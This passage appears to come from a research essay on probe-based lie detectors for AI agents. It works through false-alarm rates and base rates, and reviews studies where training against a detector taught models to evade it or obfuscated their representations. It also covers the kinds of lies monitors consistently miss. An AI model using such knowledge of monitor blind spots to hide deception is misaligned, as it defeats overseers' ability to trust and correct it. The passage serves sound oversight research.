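A stricter threshold makes things worse here, because lowering the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% halves the false flags but removes two-thirds of the true ones. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.06% for half of the flags to be correct at a catch rate of 56.8%. If 24.8% of cases were dishonest, as for Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure, about 90% of flags would be correct at the 2% setting. Nearly all of a monitor's flags can therefore be wrong in ordinary use even if most are correct on a benchmark where dishonesty is common.

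This calculation mixes units, because the catch rate is per transcript and the false alarm rate is per turn. The agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, about 28% of honest transcripts (1 − 0.98¹⁶) would contain at least one.

The AUROC suggests a much lower figure, assuming it compares whole transcripts. If so, the probe scores the honest transcript above the deceptive one in 2.1% of pairs. Those include every pair of a missed deceptive transcript and a flagged honest one. Since the probe misses 43.2% of deceptive transcripts, it can flag at most 0.021/0.432, or about 4.9%, of honest ones. That still allows up to about 4,900 false flags among the 99,900 honest cases, more than twice the figure in the table.

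### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers might also want to use a monitor's flags in training so that a model learns not to lie, but the model could learn to avoid flags instead. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that either can happen. Training was more likely to produce an honest model when the detector caught most lies, when the training method explored fewer new responses, and when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. The paper recommends a detector that catches over 90% of lies, which the AgentDecept probe doesn't do at the 2% setting. It also recommends keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

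*The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that reinforcement learning can change a model's representations enough to make a detector unreliable, even when the detector isn't used in training. When the penalties for being flagged and for diverging from the original model were both strong enough, training reliably produced honest models. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained models using internal probes for other problems, including sycophancy and harmful content. They could usually still detect the targeted concept afterwards, though often only by fitting a new probe. A monitor that compares two readouts would need both retested after each round of training, since a change in either could create false disagreements or hide real ones.

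### Using a monitor alongside other evidence

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it has no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

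The base-rate example supports the weak hope. Only 2.8% of the flagged cases are dishonest, but that is 28 times the rate in the full set, and reviewing about 2,000 cases is far easier than reviewing 100,000. If a slower check of the flagged cases, such as comparing reports with tool records, caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest cases, it would leave about 51 true flags and 20 false ones. This assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, not another probe trained on similar data.

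Probes also take little compute to run and don't depend on the model writing out its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested theirs on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task. At a 1% false alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor that read the agent's actions.

The case against relying on such a monitor is strongest when it raises no flag. In the example, it misses 43 of the 100 dishonest cases, so an unflagged case still has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being dishonest, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the check. Even this modest reduction assumes that the monitor misses lies at random, but it may consistently miss the same kinds, such as misleading truths, goals that only one persona has, and falsehoods that the model has come to represent as true. Lampinen and colleagues' factuality scores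 reversed on the topic of a long conversation. If a monitor's truth readout did the same, it would agree with the readout of what the model asserts while the model told the user something false.
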